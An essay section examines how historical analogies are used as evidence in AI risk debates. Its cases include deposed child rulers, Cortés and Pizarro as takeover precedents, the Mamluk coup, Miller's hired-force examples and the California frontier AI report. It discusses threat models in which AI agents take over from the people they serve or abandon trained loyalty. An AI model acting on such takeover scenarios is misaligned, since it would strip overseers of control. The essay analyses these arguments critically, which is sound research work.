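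## AI safety cases in which history was offered as support

Nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI systems would take over a country, so people who argue about that danger often cite cases in which a regent, an adventurer or a hired army did. Anthropic could have left the comparison to Edmund out of its account of the cheating model without losing any evidence, but the arguments in the following four cases depend at least partly on the history.

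How much a historical example can support depends on the kind of claim. One regent who seized a throne proves that it is possible for regents to do so. A claim about how frequently they do it also requires counting the regents who didn't. A claim about mechanism, such as that control over petitions made the difference, requires comparisons between regents or good evidence about how a particular one succeeded.

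These are still claims about regents, and extending them to software usually takes more evidence. But sometimes a person who feels safe about AI relies on a general rule that covers both people and machines, such as that no servant can overthrow a much richer master. One servant who did so is enough to refute the rule, without any evidence that AI systems resemble servants.

### Deposed rulers

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how AI systems might gradually gain influence at people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson objected that economists have long studied what happens when people delegate work to agents with different interests, and have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing agents to help run a kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

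Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* by naming young rulers who had fared very badly. Richard III, the official protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong also pointed readers to Wikipedia's list of rulers who lost their thrones as children.

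His conclusion was more modest than the examples. He wrote that Robin Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals stop AI systems from abusing their position. He doubted that we can count on this, but called it "a question that needs its own exploration".

One commenter objected that Armstrong's list suffered from an "obvious huge selection bias". A few cases are still enough to support his main point, that rulers can lose their thrones to their agents, an outcome economists' models rarely include. But the objection does weaken his claims that having a smarter agent was disastrous for these rulers and that agents betray their principals "to the utmost" when they can get away with it. Armstrong doesn't compare Richard with a duller protector, who might have done the same, and he leaves out any regents who could have got away with a coup but didn't try.

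The commenter proposed making better use of the history by comparing how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. Advisers usually have a bigger advantage in ability over a child than over an adult. If they depose children more often, that is some evidence that delegating to someone much more capable is dangerous. If not, the gap in ability may not matter much.

Even this comparison can go wrong, as some invented figures show.

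| | Child rulers | Adult rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rulers | 60 | 600 |
| Lost the throne to a regent or minister | 6 | 60 |
| Average years at risk | 6 | 20 |
| Losses per ruler | 10% | 10% |
| Losses per year of rule | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Child rulers were in more than three times as much danger per year as adult rulers. The difference disappears when the risk is counted per ruler, because a child ruler is at risk as a child only until he comes of age. Someone who used that count would conclude that the gap in ability makes no difference.

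A historian would also have to decide which cases count. Guangxu, for example, came to the throne as a small child, but he was 27 when Cixi confined him in 1898, and he kept his title. Regents are often relatives with their own claim to the throne, as Richard was, while an adult king's ministers usually have none. The historian could look separately at regents with no claim, who are also a closer match for an AI system. But as the commenter noted, the comparison varies the ruler's ability while the advisers' stays about the same, and the worry about AI is that the advisers will be far more capable than any so far.

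Another commenter pointed out that Robin Hanson was discussing the average agent, whereas Christiano worried that at least one powerful system would turn dangerous. If each of 100 independent systems has a 1% chance of turning dangerous, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. So even a low rate of betrayal among regents would not be very reassuring if one bad system could do enough damage.

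In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economic research and concluded that it gives little support to either side. Economists use "agency rents" to mean what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to hire it. Robin Hanson had thought Christiano was predicting enormous rents, but Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he wasn't. He thought ordinary rents could gradually make AI systems rich, and that the worst harm would come later, in a conflict that the economic models don't cover.

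Carlier and Davidson also considered a scenario in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules this out. The economist Daniel Garrett told them not to conclude from the literature that such outcomes "cannot happen". After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. So economists may well not have found smarter agents to be worse, but hardly any of them had studied the question.

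This exchange contains no slip. Carlier and Davidson summarised Armstrong as saying that the models assume enforceable contracts and that institutions might fail to enforce them against advanced AI. They kept his conditional conclusion and left out the monarchs. They thought the assumption was reasonable for AI systems about as smart as people, since users would stop employing systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. In a footnote they recommended studying how rulers have protected themselves from their own guards. That is only a suggestion, and its value doesn't depend on how Edward V died.

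### Conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used history to answer people who believed a different general rule, that an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. He warned that he was not a historian and that his cases didn't "prove anything about AI".

He claimed that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with few resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little local knowledge, and infighting. He concluded that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances "isn't as implausible" as some people think.

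Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he controlled the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the larger Inca empire. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon. If these accounts are right, a force can conquer a region without being more powerful than everyone else in it.

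It is debatable whether the conquistadors' forces were small. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final assault, so roughly 1% of the attackers were Spanish. Kokotajlo answers that winning allies was one of the conquistadors' skills, and that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled over their former allies. This gave him the idea that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might be in charge by the end of the war.

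Readers also disputed the role of disease. Matthew Barnett argued that American civilisations fell mainly because smallpox and other Old World diseases had devastated them. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that Cortés would have been hugely outnumbered anyway. A force of 500 facing an empire of 5 million would be outnumbered 10,000 to 1, and still 1,000 to 1 if disease cut the empire's strength by 90%.

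Barnett thought that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody is left to give or carry out orders. If it loses 99.9% of its strength, the ratio falls to 10 to 1, and the Spanish victory is much less surprising. One reader suggested settling the question with a survey of societies that had suffered losses on this scale. (The historian Peter Turchin notes that Egypt's rulers kept power through the Black Death, which killed more than half the population, but half is a long way from nine-tenths.)

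In Kokotajlo's essay, smallpox spread after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city. Disease may therefore explain why the final siege succeeded, but not how Cortés captured the emperor. Afonso is the better answer to Barnett, though he captured ports rather than whole empires. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso's assault on Aden failed that year, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515.

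These disputes matter if the conquests are used as support, because if disease was the main cause of the Spanish victory, Mexico no longer shows that a modest lead in technology and cunning is enough for conquest. They matter much less if the conquests only suggest what to study. Barnett's own reading of the history led him to a different suggestion, that researchers should consider whether AI systems might use pandemics against people. Researchers can study both pandemics and AI advisers in wartime whoever is right about Mexico.

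Kokotajlo says that if he is wrong about the conquistadors' cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won without it. That follows only if no other large advantage explains their victory. One commenter cited a military historian who thought that Indigenous American military technology was thousands of years behind Europe's. If so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are evidence about large advantages rather than modest ones.

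Kokotajlo also defends himself against the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three conquerors from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. He adds that he had not yet heard of Afonso that morning. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar story from around the same time, and did.

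This was a real prediction, which most historical analogies don't provide. But Kokotajlo hadn't said how similar the story had to be, or how long he would search before accepting that the prediction had failed. Some expeditions also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that Florida had no empire to capture. His claim would then apply only to places with a central ruler whom an invader can seize. This narrower claim is more interesting because it raises the question of how centralised the institutions around an AI system should be.

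After the argument about disease, Kokotajlo qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew this caveat based on new evidence from three long history books, which the essay doesn't name. The withdrawal appears only in the opening summary, and the caveat is still there further down, so two people could quote different conclusions from the same page.

In a draft summary of the essay for a newsletter, Barnett wrote that we might expect an AI coalition to be able to take over much of the world without a large technological lead. This is slightly stronger than Kokotajlo's "isn't as implausible", but the draft also included Barnett's own objections.

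### Egypt's slave soldiers

*al-Mamluk Takeover* (2025) is a comic essay that retells a coup in medieval Egypt in the vocabulary of machine learning. The Mamluks were soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought as boys and trained for 10 to 15 years. By the end of training, they had converted to Islam, and the sultan had freed them and granted them land. To stop them from founding dynasties, the state barred their sons from becoming Mamluks and took back the land when a Mamluk died.

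Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand of these boys. He died while his army was fighting crusaders, and his heir, Turanshah, threatened to purge the senior Mamluks. They killed Turanshah on 2 May 1250, and the Mamluks then ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years.

The essay concludes that "initial alignment is not a guarantee of enduring alignment" and that AI alignment is less about superintelligence than about the ordinary problems of delegation. According to a footnote, anyone who concludes that using AI agents is like owning slave soldiers should "touch grass". The essay contains so many jokes that it is hard to tell how much of the comparison it is meant to defend.

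A single case can support the first conclusion, that thorough training doesn't always produce lasting loyalty. The history can't support the second, which is a claim about priorities in AI safety. The Mamluks took over without superhuman intelligence, so a takeover doesn't require it, but it could still make one much more likely.

The mechanism is also unclear. The Mamluks may have stopped being loyal once obedience threatened their lives. Or their training may have worked very well but made them loyal to al-Salih personally, not to his family. The essay doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different questions about AI. If the second is right, a developer should ask what a model does when the people it learned to obey are replaced.

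The essay also calls the failure of alignment a "civilizational upgrade", since Cairo flourished under the Mamluks and they defeated the Mongols. It quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, whom a Mamluk sultan had made a judge and who saw the Mamluks' arrival as a blessing from God. One commenter replied that the Mamluks had reasons to want a prosperous society, whereas AI systems might not need people at all. This difference is critical to whether an AI takeover would turn out well, but irrelevant to whether trained loyalty can fail.

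One reader of *al-Mamluk Takeover* thanked the author for some "useful intuition pumps", meaning stories that bring out an intuition. Another came closer to using the history as support. He quoted Turchin's view that Mamluk rule was stable because the number of soldiers bought each year controlled the size of the elite, and added that an AI empire might be stable too, which the essay had not claimed. But he was half joking, and he gave a separate reason, that the AI would control industry and research.

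### Thirteen precedents

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the American economist James Miller (2026) explicitly offers history as support for warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He notes that people can easily dismiss these warnings because superintelligence has never existed. To show that the warnings "track recurring failure modes in our world", he pairs thirteen risks with examples from history, business and biology. He grants that superintelligence won't repeat any of these examples exactly.

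The third risk is that we may hire powerful AI systems as if they were loyal contractors and give them control of important institutions without making their interests match ours. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs this risk with ten historical cases, most of them involving soldiers.

| Hired force | What it did | What happened to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Rome's Praetorian Guard | Killed emperors and auctioned the throne | Emperors died, but Rome went on having emperors |
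| Ottoman Janissaries | Mutinied and killed a reforming sultan | The dynasty survived and destroyed them in 1826 |
| Mamluks | Killed the sultan's heir | The dynasty lost Egypt |
| Carthage's mercenaries | Revolted over pay | Carthage survived, much weaker |
| Germanic warriors in Britain | Revolted as payments faltered | Local rulers lost much of lowland Britain |
| Catalan Company | Ravaged Thrace and seized Athens | The Byzantine emperor lost revenue and territory |
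| Polish troops in Haiti | Some deserted or joined the rebels | France's campaign failed |
| Microsoft, hired by IBM | Licensed its system to other manufacturers | IBM lost control of the market |
| Wagner Group | Marched towards Moscow in 2023 | The Russian government survived |
| Rapid Support Forces in Sudan | Went to war with the army in 2023 | A civil war for control of the country |

These cases easily establish that a hired force can turn on its employer, but they don't show how often this happens, because Miller chose cases that went badly. A list of hired forces that stayed loyal, such as the Swiss guards who died protecting Pope Clement VII in 1527 and those who died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792, would be just as selective. Even among Miller's cases, the hired force clearly replaced its employer in only two, the Mamluks and the Germanic warriors.

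Miller's is a third such case, because he makes a mistake about the Catalans. He writes that they carved their state out of imperial territory, but Athens belonged to a French nobleman, Walter of Brienne. Walter had hired the Catalans and then tried to dismiss most of them without paying what he owed. They killed him in battle in 1311 and took his duchy. The true story fits Miller's argument better than his version does. The mistake would hardly matter if he were only looking for ideas, but anyone using his account to count outcomes would record this one incorrectly.

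The ten cases also differ in mechanism. Carthage's mercenaries, the Germanic warriors and Walter's Catalans all had grievances about pay, and AI systems aren't paid. By Miller's account, Microsoft had secured the right to license its system to others, so it didn't betray IBM. The Poles had learned that they were there to help force people back into slavery, and most readers will be glad that some refused. An AI system that refused to take part in an atrocity would resemble those who refused, and it isn't obvious that its developers should call this a failure.

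In most of the military cases, the employer had no other force strong enough to stop the one it had hired. This could be the critical feature. An organisation can check for it without knowing the history of Carthage, by asking whether it could still shut down an AI system and do the work some other way.

The thirteen pairings concern thirteen different risks, so they can support one another only if they are all cases of some general claim. The sixth pairing, for example, includes a fungus that makes infected ants climb to a good place for spreading its spores. The fungus may be relevant to whether AI could manipulate people, but it has no bearing on whether hired soldiers rebel.

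Miller ends with a general claim that a weaker party loses control when it comes to depend on something stronger whose aims differ from its own. He would have to define depending, being stronger and losing control before anyone could look for exceptions. The variety of his cases would then be useful evidence, because a pattern that held for soldiers, banks and cancer cells couldn't depend on human ambition. His fourth pairing comes closest to a general claim that can be tested. It describes Soviet factories and milk suppliers that met a target while defeating its purpose. This is Goodhart's law, which researchers have tested directly on AI models.

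How Miller found his cases matters more than how many he has. In the earlier example, a match found by searching 200 episodes had a likelihood ratio of about 1.00004. Thirteen independent matches of that kind would have a combined ratio of only about 1.0005, while thirteen cases chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, each with a ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of about 1.6 million. Miller's cases also aren't independent. Cancer illustrates both the pursuit of power and the selection of deceptive systems, and factory farming also appears in two sections.

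All thirteen could still be relevant to the broad conclusion that superintelligence is dangerous, since one disaster would be enough. If each risk had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 23%, but it would be only 2% if all thirteen described the same problem. The first three overlap a good deal, since they all involve losing power to a stronger party. The 2% figure would also need separate evidence, because a list of things that went wrong doesn't give a rate.

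Miller says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI and couldn't have produced it otherwise. A language model can find a historical match for almost any claim in seconds, so his search could cover far more episodes than one person remembers. He could also quickly check the pattern by asking the model for ten powerful hired forces that stayed loyal. If it finds them just as easily, the original ten are weak evidence that such forces tend to rebel.

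One reader said the essay would be their "go-to reference" whenever someone asked how an AI could take over. That is a fair use of the essay, since the question is about what could happen and the essay describes ways in which people have taken over. But Miller's conclusion that we are taking on "roles that history has already shown to be fatally exposed" goes further than his cases, since several of the employers in his third pairing survived.

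Miller uses the same three conquests as Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo concluded that a takeover is less implausible than some people think, whereas Miller says that a superintelligence could steer human institutions in whatever direction it needed. But Miller doesn't cite Kokotajlo and assumes a far larger gap in ability, so he is making a separate, bolder argument rather than repeating Kokotajlo's without its caveat.

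### An attempt to count

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate frequencies from reference classes to which superhuman AI might belong, including newly dominant species, inventions that once seemed threatening, and products with serious defects. Depending on how he combined the classes, the probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%.

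He calls the work rough and offers the numbers as a starting point. The choice of average can make a large difference. His estimate of the share of species that die out because a much more intelligent one appears is 6.69% with a weighted arithmetic mean, but 0.524% with a weighted geometric mean, which a few high figures affect much less.

No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff has to start from an assumption to estimate the risk for that class. He uses a standard one, under which the estimated chance for the next invention is 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions and no extinctions. Counting 81 threatening inventions gives about 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into seven categories and treating each category as one trial gives about 6%. His own estimates for this class run from 0.61% to 6.33%.

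He says that reference classes provide a "non-speculative" case for concern about AI, which seems too generous when the estimates range so widely. But he shows that a high estimate depends on the comparison with what humans have done to other animals, so readers who give that comparison more weight should be more worried.

### One comparison written three ways

The Mamluk comparison can be a suggestion, a claim of possibility or a claim of probability, depending on how somebody words it.

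As a suggestion, the analogy might read: "The Mamluks served the sultan who trained them and then killed his heir. Does a model trained to obey one group of people go on obeying when another group takes charge?" This version doesn't require showing that the history is accurate, only giving a reason to think the question is worth the effort of answering. That effort is fairly small here. Researchers could train a model to follow one group's instructions, tell it that a second group has legitimately taken over, and see whose instructions it follows.

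As a claim of possibility, it might read: "Long training in loyalty does not guarantee obedience, because soldiers trained from boyhood overthrew the dynasty they served." The author then needs good evidence that the training took place, that it was meant to produce loyalty to the dynasty and not just to one sultan, and that the soldiers carried out the coup. This evidence would refute the general rule that long training in loyalty guarantees obedience. To say that an AI system could do the same, she also needs evidence about AI, for example that a trained model has turned against a new group in a test, and that a deployed model could get control of something as important as the sultan's army.

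As a claim about probability, it might read, "An AI system that runs a country's defences will probably take power from the government." To support this, the author needs a complete reference class, meaning all the rulers who depended on slave soldiers, and a comparison with rulers who depended on free ones. She also needs evidence that whatever caused any difference between the two groups operates in AI systems that have real power and a reason to keep it. If slave soldiers took power from fewer than half of the rulers who depended on them, she would need evidence from AI itself to justify "probably".

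## Whether to ban, label or permit loose analogies

The three wordings of the Mamluk comparison need different evidence, but a reader may not notice which one the author chose. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people consistently mistake analogies about AI risk for arguments, and that authors often intend them that way. He had earlier disputed the role of smallpox in Kokotajlo's account of Mexico, but here he objects to the use of such analogies in general.

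He collects ten comparisons, most by well-known people, that liken AI to an alien species, an octopus that hasn't evolved yet, an engineered virus or something programmers have summoned. He thinks these establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave. Listeners still come away thinking the speaker has a specific and credible model of AI, even if nobody has one and the speaker never claimed to.

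He therefore advises people to largely stop relying on analogies and argue directly about AI. He would still allow an analogy that explains a concept or shows what someone has in mind. He would also accept one as part of a reference class, if the author has deliberately searched for all the relevant cases.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, told an interviewer that developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young and still maul its owner as an adult, however well the owner raised it. Barnett accepts that the comparison conveys a logical possibility that an AI system could turn out dangerous despite good treatment. But he sees no reason to compare AI to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever if the comparison is meant to show that this outcome is plausible.

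One reader replied that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett answered that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers select for it when they train AI. His answer is better because he gives a cause, while the reader only counts species. But it raises the question of how reliably training selects for good behaviour, which nobody can answer by studying either animal.

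His other example is the comparison between AI training and human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but most people don't make that their goal. Some researchers infer that an AI system trained for one goal may likewise end up pursuing another. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to what a person learns in one lifetime.

He cites an objection by Quintin Pope, another writer on AI. The researchers need a case in which one system learns in one environment and then behaves differently in another. Pope argues that modern people learned in the modern environment, not the ancestral one, so they are more like a fresh version of the system trained on different data. A reader replied that genes are the most fixed part of a person, as trained parameters are in a model, and that our genes come mostly from ancestors who lived before farming. Anyone who uses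 the comparison therefore has to say which part of a person corresponds to the trained model.

Barnett also accuses people who worry about AI of criticising only the analogies they dislike, such as those comparing AI to a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra, for instance, pointed out that people designed Google Maps and wrote its code, which isn't how developers produce modern AI systems. Barnett agrees with her and asks for the same rigour about the chimpanzee analogy.

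His evidence of bias is mostly his own experience. He recalls meeting more resistance when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he thinks a comparison to aliens would have met. A fairly innocent explanation is that people have limited time and spend it criticising bad arguments for conclusions they think are wrong. Even then, weak arguments for a forum's most popular views would go unexamined.

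### What a ban would cost

One reader suggested ranking analogies low as evidence. Anyone could offer an analogy or answer one with another, but a good model or a reference class would outrank both. This works only while people agree on the reference class. If each person rejects the other's class, they are exchanging analogies again, even if they now express them as percentages.

David Manheim, another commenter, doubted that Barnett had anything to replace analogies with. Nobody can observe future AI systems, and Barnett calls his own forecast a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim thought this was reasoning by analogy "with extra steps", because informal reasoning is full of metaphors and readers couldn't see how Barnett had reached his forecast.

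The forecast describes AI systems "born directly into our society" and providing friendship to hundreds of millions of people. A critic said this makes readers think of children, and that a hidden analogy is worse than an open one because it can pass for a technical argument. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to be evocative, and added a paragraph saying it was not an argument. He was writing about this problem and had already hinted at the passage's purpose, but a reader still took it as an argument.

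A complete ban would also be unworkable. Researchers call a number used in training a "reward" and a part of a language model "attention", and both words began as comparisons with minds. Barnett doesn't ask for a ban that strict, but even a milder norm can suppress good analogies along with bad ones. If people have to justify every analogy, many won't offer any, including some who had thought of a useful one. In the earlier screening example, banning the extra 900 candidates would have avoided 900 studies but lost five true hypotheses. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how important those five were.

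Chris Leong, a third commenter, called giving up analogies "uniform disarmament", arguing that most people need something concrete to understand an argument. This is a reason to use analogies in persuasion, but it doesn't make them better evidence. More usefully, he suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and having the author explain why the first fits better, or where AI lies between the two.

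Leong thought the interview with Cotra had already offered a rival analogy by discussing AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett replied that well-informed optimists don't think of AI that way. Pairing analogies therefore works only if people on the other side would choose the rival analogy themselves.

### "AI is different"

In 2026 another critic made a related charge of selectivity, arguing that people who worry about AI often answer reassuring precedents by saying that AI is different. For example, when told that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any captive. When told that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximise anything, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to.

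The critic objects that this answer could be used to dismiss any precedent. Nobody has specified the future system, so people describing it can say it differs in whatever way they need, and no observation of present systems counts against their claim. The critic thinks this helps explain why well-informed people who share the same facts give estimates of the risk as far apart as 1% and 50%.

Some differences do matter, however. Electricity, television and the internet didn't automate all intellectual work, but this is poor evidence that AI won't, because AI systems, unlike those technologies, can do intellectual work themselves. Anyone can check this difference, and it bears directly on the conclusion.

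The critic also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people making armchair predictions about an unprecedented technology should expect to do even worse. That is a good reason for humility, but it counts against the reassuring precedents too, because a precedent is useful only to someone who knows why it turned out as it did.

A fair rule would treat welcome and unwelcome comparisons alike. Anyone who points out a difference between the things being compared should say which cause it affects and in which direction, then apply the same point to every other comparison under discussion. We can test this rule on one reassuring comparison and one alarming one.

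| Difference | Rulers kept control of forced labourers | The Mamluks overthrew a dynasty |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be far more capable than the people in charge | Less reassuring | More alarming |
| Developers can copy, test and retrain a model | More reassuring | Less alarming |
| AI may not fear punishment or death | Less reassuring, because fear helped keep labourers obedient | Less alarming, because fear of a purge may have caused the coup |

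Mentioning only greater capability is as selective as mentioning only retraining. The absence of fear weakens both comparisons, so anyone who uses it to dismiss the comparison with the labourers must also rely less on the one with the Mamluks. The rule doesn't show how large any of these effects is, but it does stop people from applying a difference only to the precedents they dislike.

### Labels and the California report

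The simplest remedy is to label the analogy's role, for example by writing "regents suggested this question and are not evidence for the answer". This helps prevent readers from mistaking a suggestion for support, but it doesn't help once another author repeats the claim without the label, as authors in Greenberg's citation network did when they dropped the word "may".

Nobody seems to have tested labels of this kind, which are more specific than the general warnings that barely helped readers of fiction. An experimenter could adapt Blanchette and Dunbar's method by giving one group a paper about mail assistants with the label and another group the same paper without it. A week later, she would ask both groups what the paper had found and how likely they thought it was.

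*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, contains a prominent label of this kind. The report sets out principles for governing the most capable AI models. It recommends that AI companies disclose more and that independent experts check their claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

They draw on the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Their 1998 settlement with American states cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. A 1968 report for the oil industry warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, but the industry later told the public that such projections were speculative.

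Bommasani and colleagues then say they don't mean to suggest that AI will follow the same trajectory or incentives, or that AI companies have the same motives. They add that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

Despite this disclaimer, they use the history as support. They list case comparisons among the kinds of evidence that policymakers can use to predict outcomes in new fields. In their summary, they recommend drawing on industry expertise while verifying safety claims independently, and they justify this by saying that case studies of consumer products and energy show the benefits. Without those cases, the reader has less reason to accept the recommendation.

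The disclaimer also concedes too much. Tobacco companies hid what they knew because disclosure threatened their sales. Their case is relevant to AI companies only if AI companies have a comparable incentive, so a paper that uses the case shouldn't disclaim that incentive. Elsewhere Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies need a return on investment, and that the leading AI developers know the most about their own models' risks. They could have said that AI companies share these two features with tobacco companies, and that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will behave the same way.

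With that narrower label, the history would support the claim that companies can fail to publish what they know about the dangers of their products. It doesn't establish how often this happens, and some people who commented on a draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were. A state could accept that objection and still require checks, if the checks were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

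### Differences and searches

Listing disanalogies guards against carrying over more from the source than the shared features justify. Bommasani and colleagues also do this. They say that society had decades to debate seat belts but has much less time with AI, and that a state can regulate buildings within its borders more easily than computing. A person can also reduce her own risk by wearing a seat belt, but she can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

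They don't always say what a difference does to the conclusion. The early internet's designers left security flaws that later became very hard to remove, and Bommasani and colleagues infer that governments should act early on AI. They note that developers can test AI systems in isolation and have more control over their release, but say that the principle remains "equally applicable". These differences seem to weaken it, though. If a company can withdraw a faulty model and replace it, an early mistake is less permanent than a flaw in the internet's foundations. (Nobody can withdraw a model that anyone was free to download, so the principle may be stronger for some models than for others.)

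A list of differences is useful only if the author explains which ones matter. No experiment seems to have tested whether such lists make readers more careful. A long list of harmless differences could even make a weak comparison look well examined.

Reporting how many sources the author searched addresses selection, the problem that a match can look like a striking coincidence when it was easy to find. The table covers an author who reports only that she found a match. As before, each episode has a 15% chance of matching if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false.

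| Episodes searched | Chance of a match if true | Chance of a match if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 96% | 64% | 1.5 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 1.08 |

A reader who is given one example of a regent and no number can't tell which ratio to use. She would learn even more if the author also reported how many episodes matched. Seven or eight matches out of 50 episodes would fit a true hypothesis, and two or three would fit a false one.

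Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This helps explain how a government can miss its chance, but a sample chosen this way tends to leave out industries that disclosed their risks voluntarily. Some commenters on the draft suggested other cases or complained that it left out policy failures.

The authors recommend simulations of AI risk by citing the oil companies' climate models, an example that was also chosen partly in hindsight. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, but we know this only because the warming happened. The authors don't say how many industrial forecasts of disaster turned out to be wrong.

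Researchers usually can't count their sources exactly, because they can't list every episode they half remember. A rough figure such as "about thirty, from memory" would still be better than nothing, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers who see the figure would discount the match.

### Direct arguments and tests fixed in advance

Replacing the analogy with a direct argument is the most thorough way to keep readers from mistaking a suggestion for support, because it leaves no comparison to misread. Bommasani and colleagues have much of the material for such an argument. They cite a 2024 index that scored major AI developers on transparency, with averages of 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models after release.

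These scores show that outsiders know too little to check the companies' claims, a point that doesn't need the tobacco analogy, but not that an AI company would mislead the public if it discovered a serious danger. The argument relied on the tobacco history for that premise, so anyone who removes the history needs either evidence about how AI companies behave or a weaker conclusion.

Arguing directly, without the analogy, can also hide a mistake. An author could delete the comparison to regents and write only that systems which control information tend to acquire power. This sounds like a finding about systems, and the reader can no longer see that it began as a comparison. An author who removes the analogy should also give up any confidence she got from it, but nobody appears to have tested whether authors do this.

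Fixing the test in advance addresses the mistake of counting an analogy as confirmed whatever happens. An author who writes down beforehand what would count against her hypothesis can't reinterpret the hypothesis afterwards without someone noticing. Neither the Waluigi conjecture nor Anthropic's comparison with Edmund had such a test. Evans's team registered some of its questions in advance, but no one seems to have compared borrowed ideas that had a fixed test with ones that didn't.

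This remedy is least useful for claims about AI systems that don't exist yet. The author can still name an observation that would change her mind and a date when she will look for it. If she can't think of such an observation, other people should cite her only for raising the question.

### A record for the regent

Keeping a record of an analogy becomes worthwhile when a team is about to spend months on the idea or publish it, but is unnecessary for a remark made over lunch. The researcher who thought of the regent could apply all five remedies in half a page.

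| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Role | Regents suggested the question. They are not evidence about mail assistants. |
| Hypothesis | Managers who rely on the summary lose track of important messages that it leaves out. |
| Search | I considered about 30 episodes from memory and chose the most vivid. Private secretaries are a rival comparison and seem much less alarming. |
| Critical difference | Managers can open their own inboxes. If they still do, the comparison fails. |
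| Other difference | The assistant may have no ambition. This doesn't affect the hypothesis. |
| Direct argument | People can't take account of messages they haven't read, and some managers read only the summary. |
| Test | The assistant summarises mail for 200 managers. Half see only the summary and half see only the full inbox. After four weeks, all of them answer questions about important messages that the summaries left out. |
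| Drop the hypothesis if | The 95% interval for the gap in scores lies entirely below 10 percentage points. |

The test is large enough to have a fair chance of proving her wrong. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval will extend about 5.5 points either side of the measured gap. If there is really no gap, she has about a 94% chance of having to drop the hypothesis. With 20 managers in each group, the interval would extend more than 12 points either side, and she could drop the hypothesis only if the managers who saw just the summary did better.

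If she had claimed that the assistant will end up ruling the company, ambition might be a critical difference, and she would learn almost nothing from the quiz. She would see this when writing the record's entries, before she recruited anyone.

The second author, who cites her for a "concern" about mail assistants, will read her paper but not her files. She should therefore put the caveat in the same sentence as the regent analogy, such as "Regents suggested this question, which nobody has yet tested on managers." Anyone quoting the sentence would have to remove the caveat deliberately.
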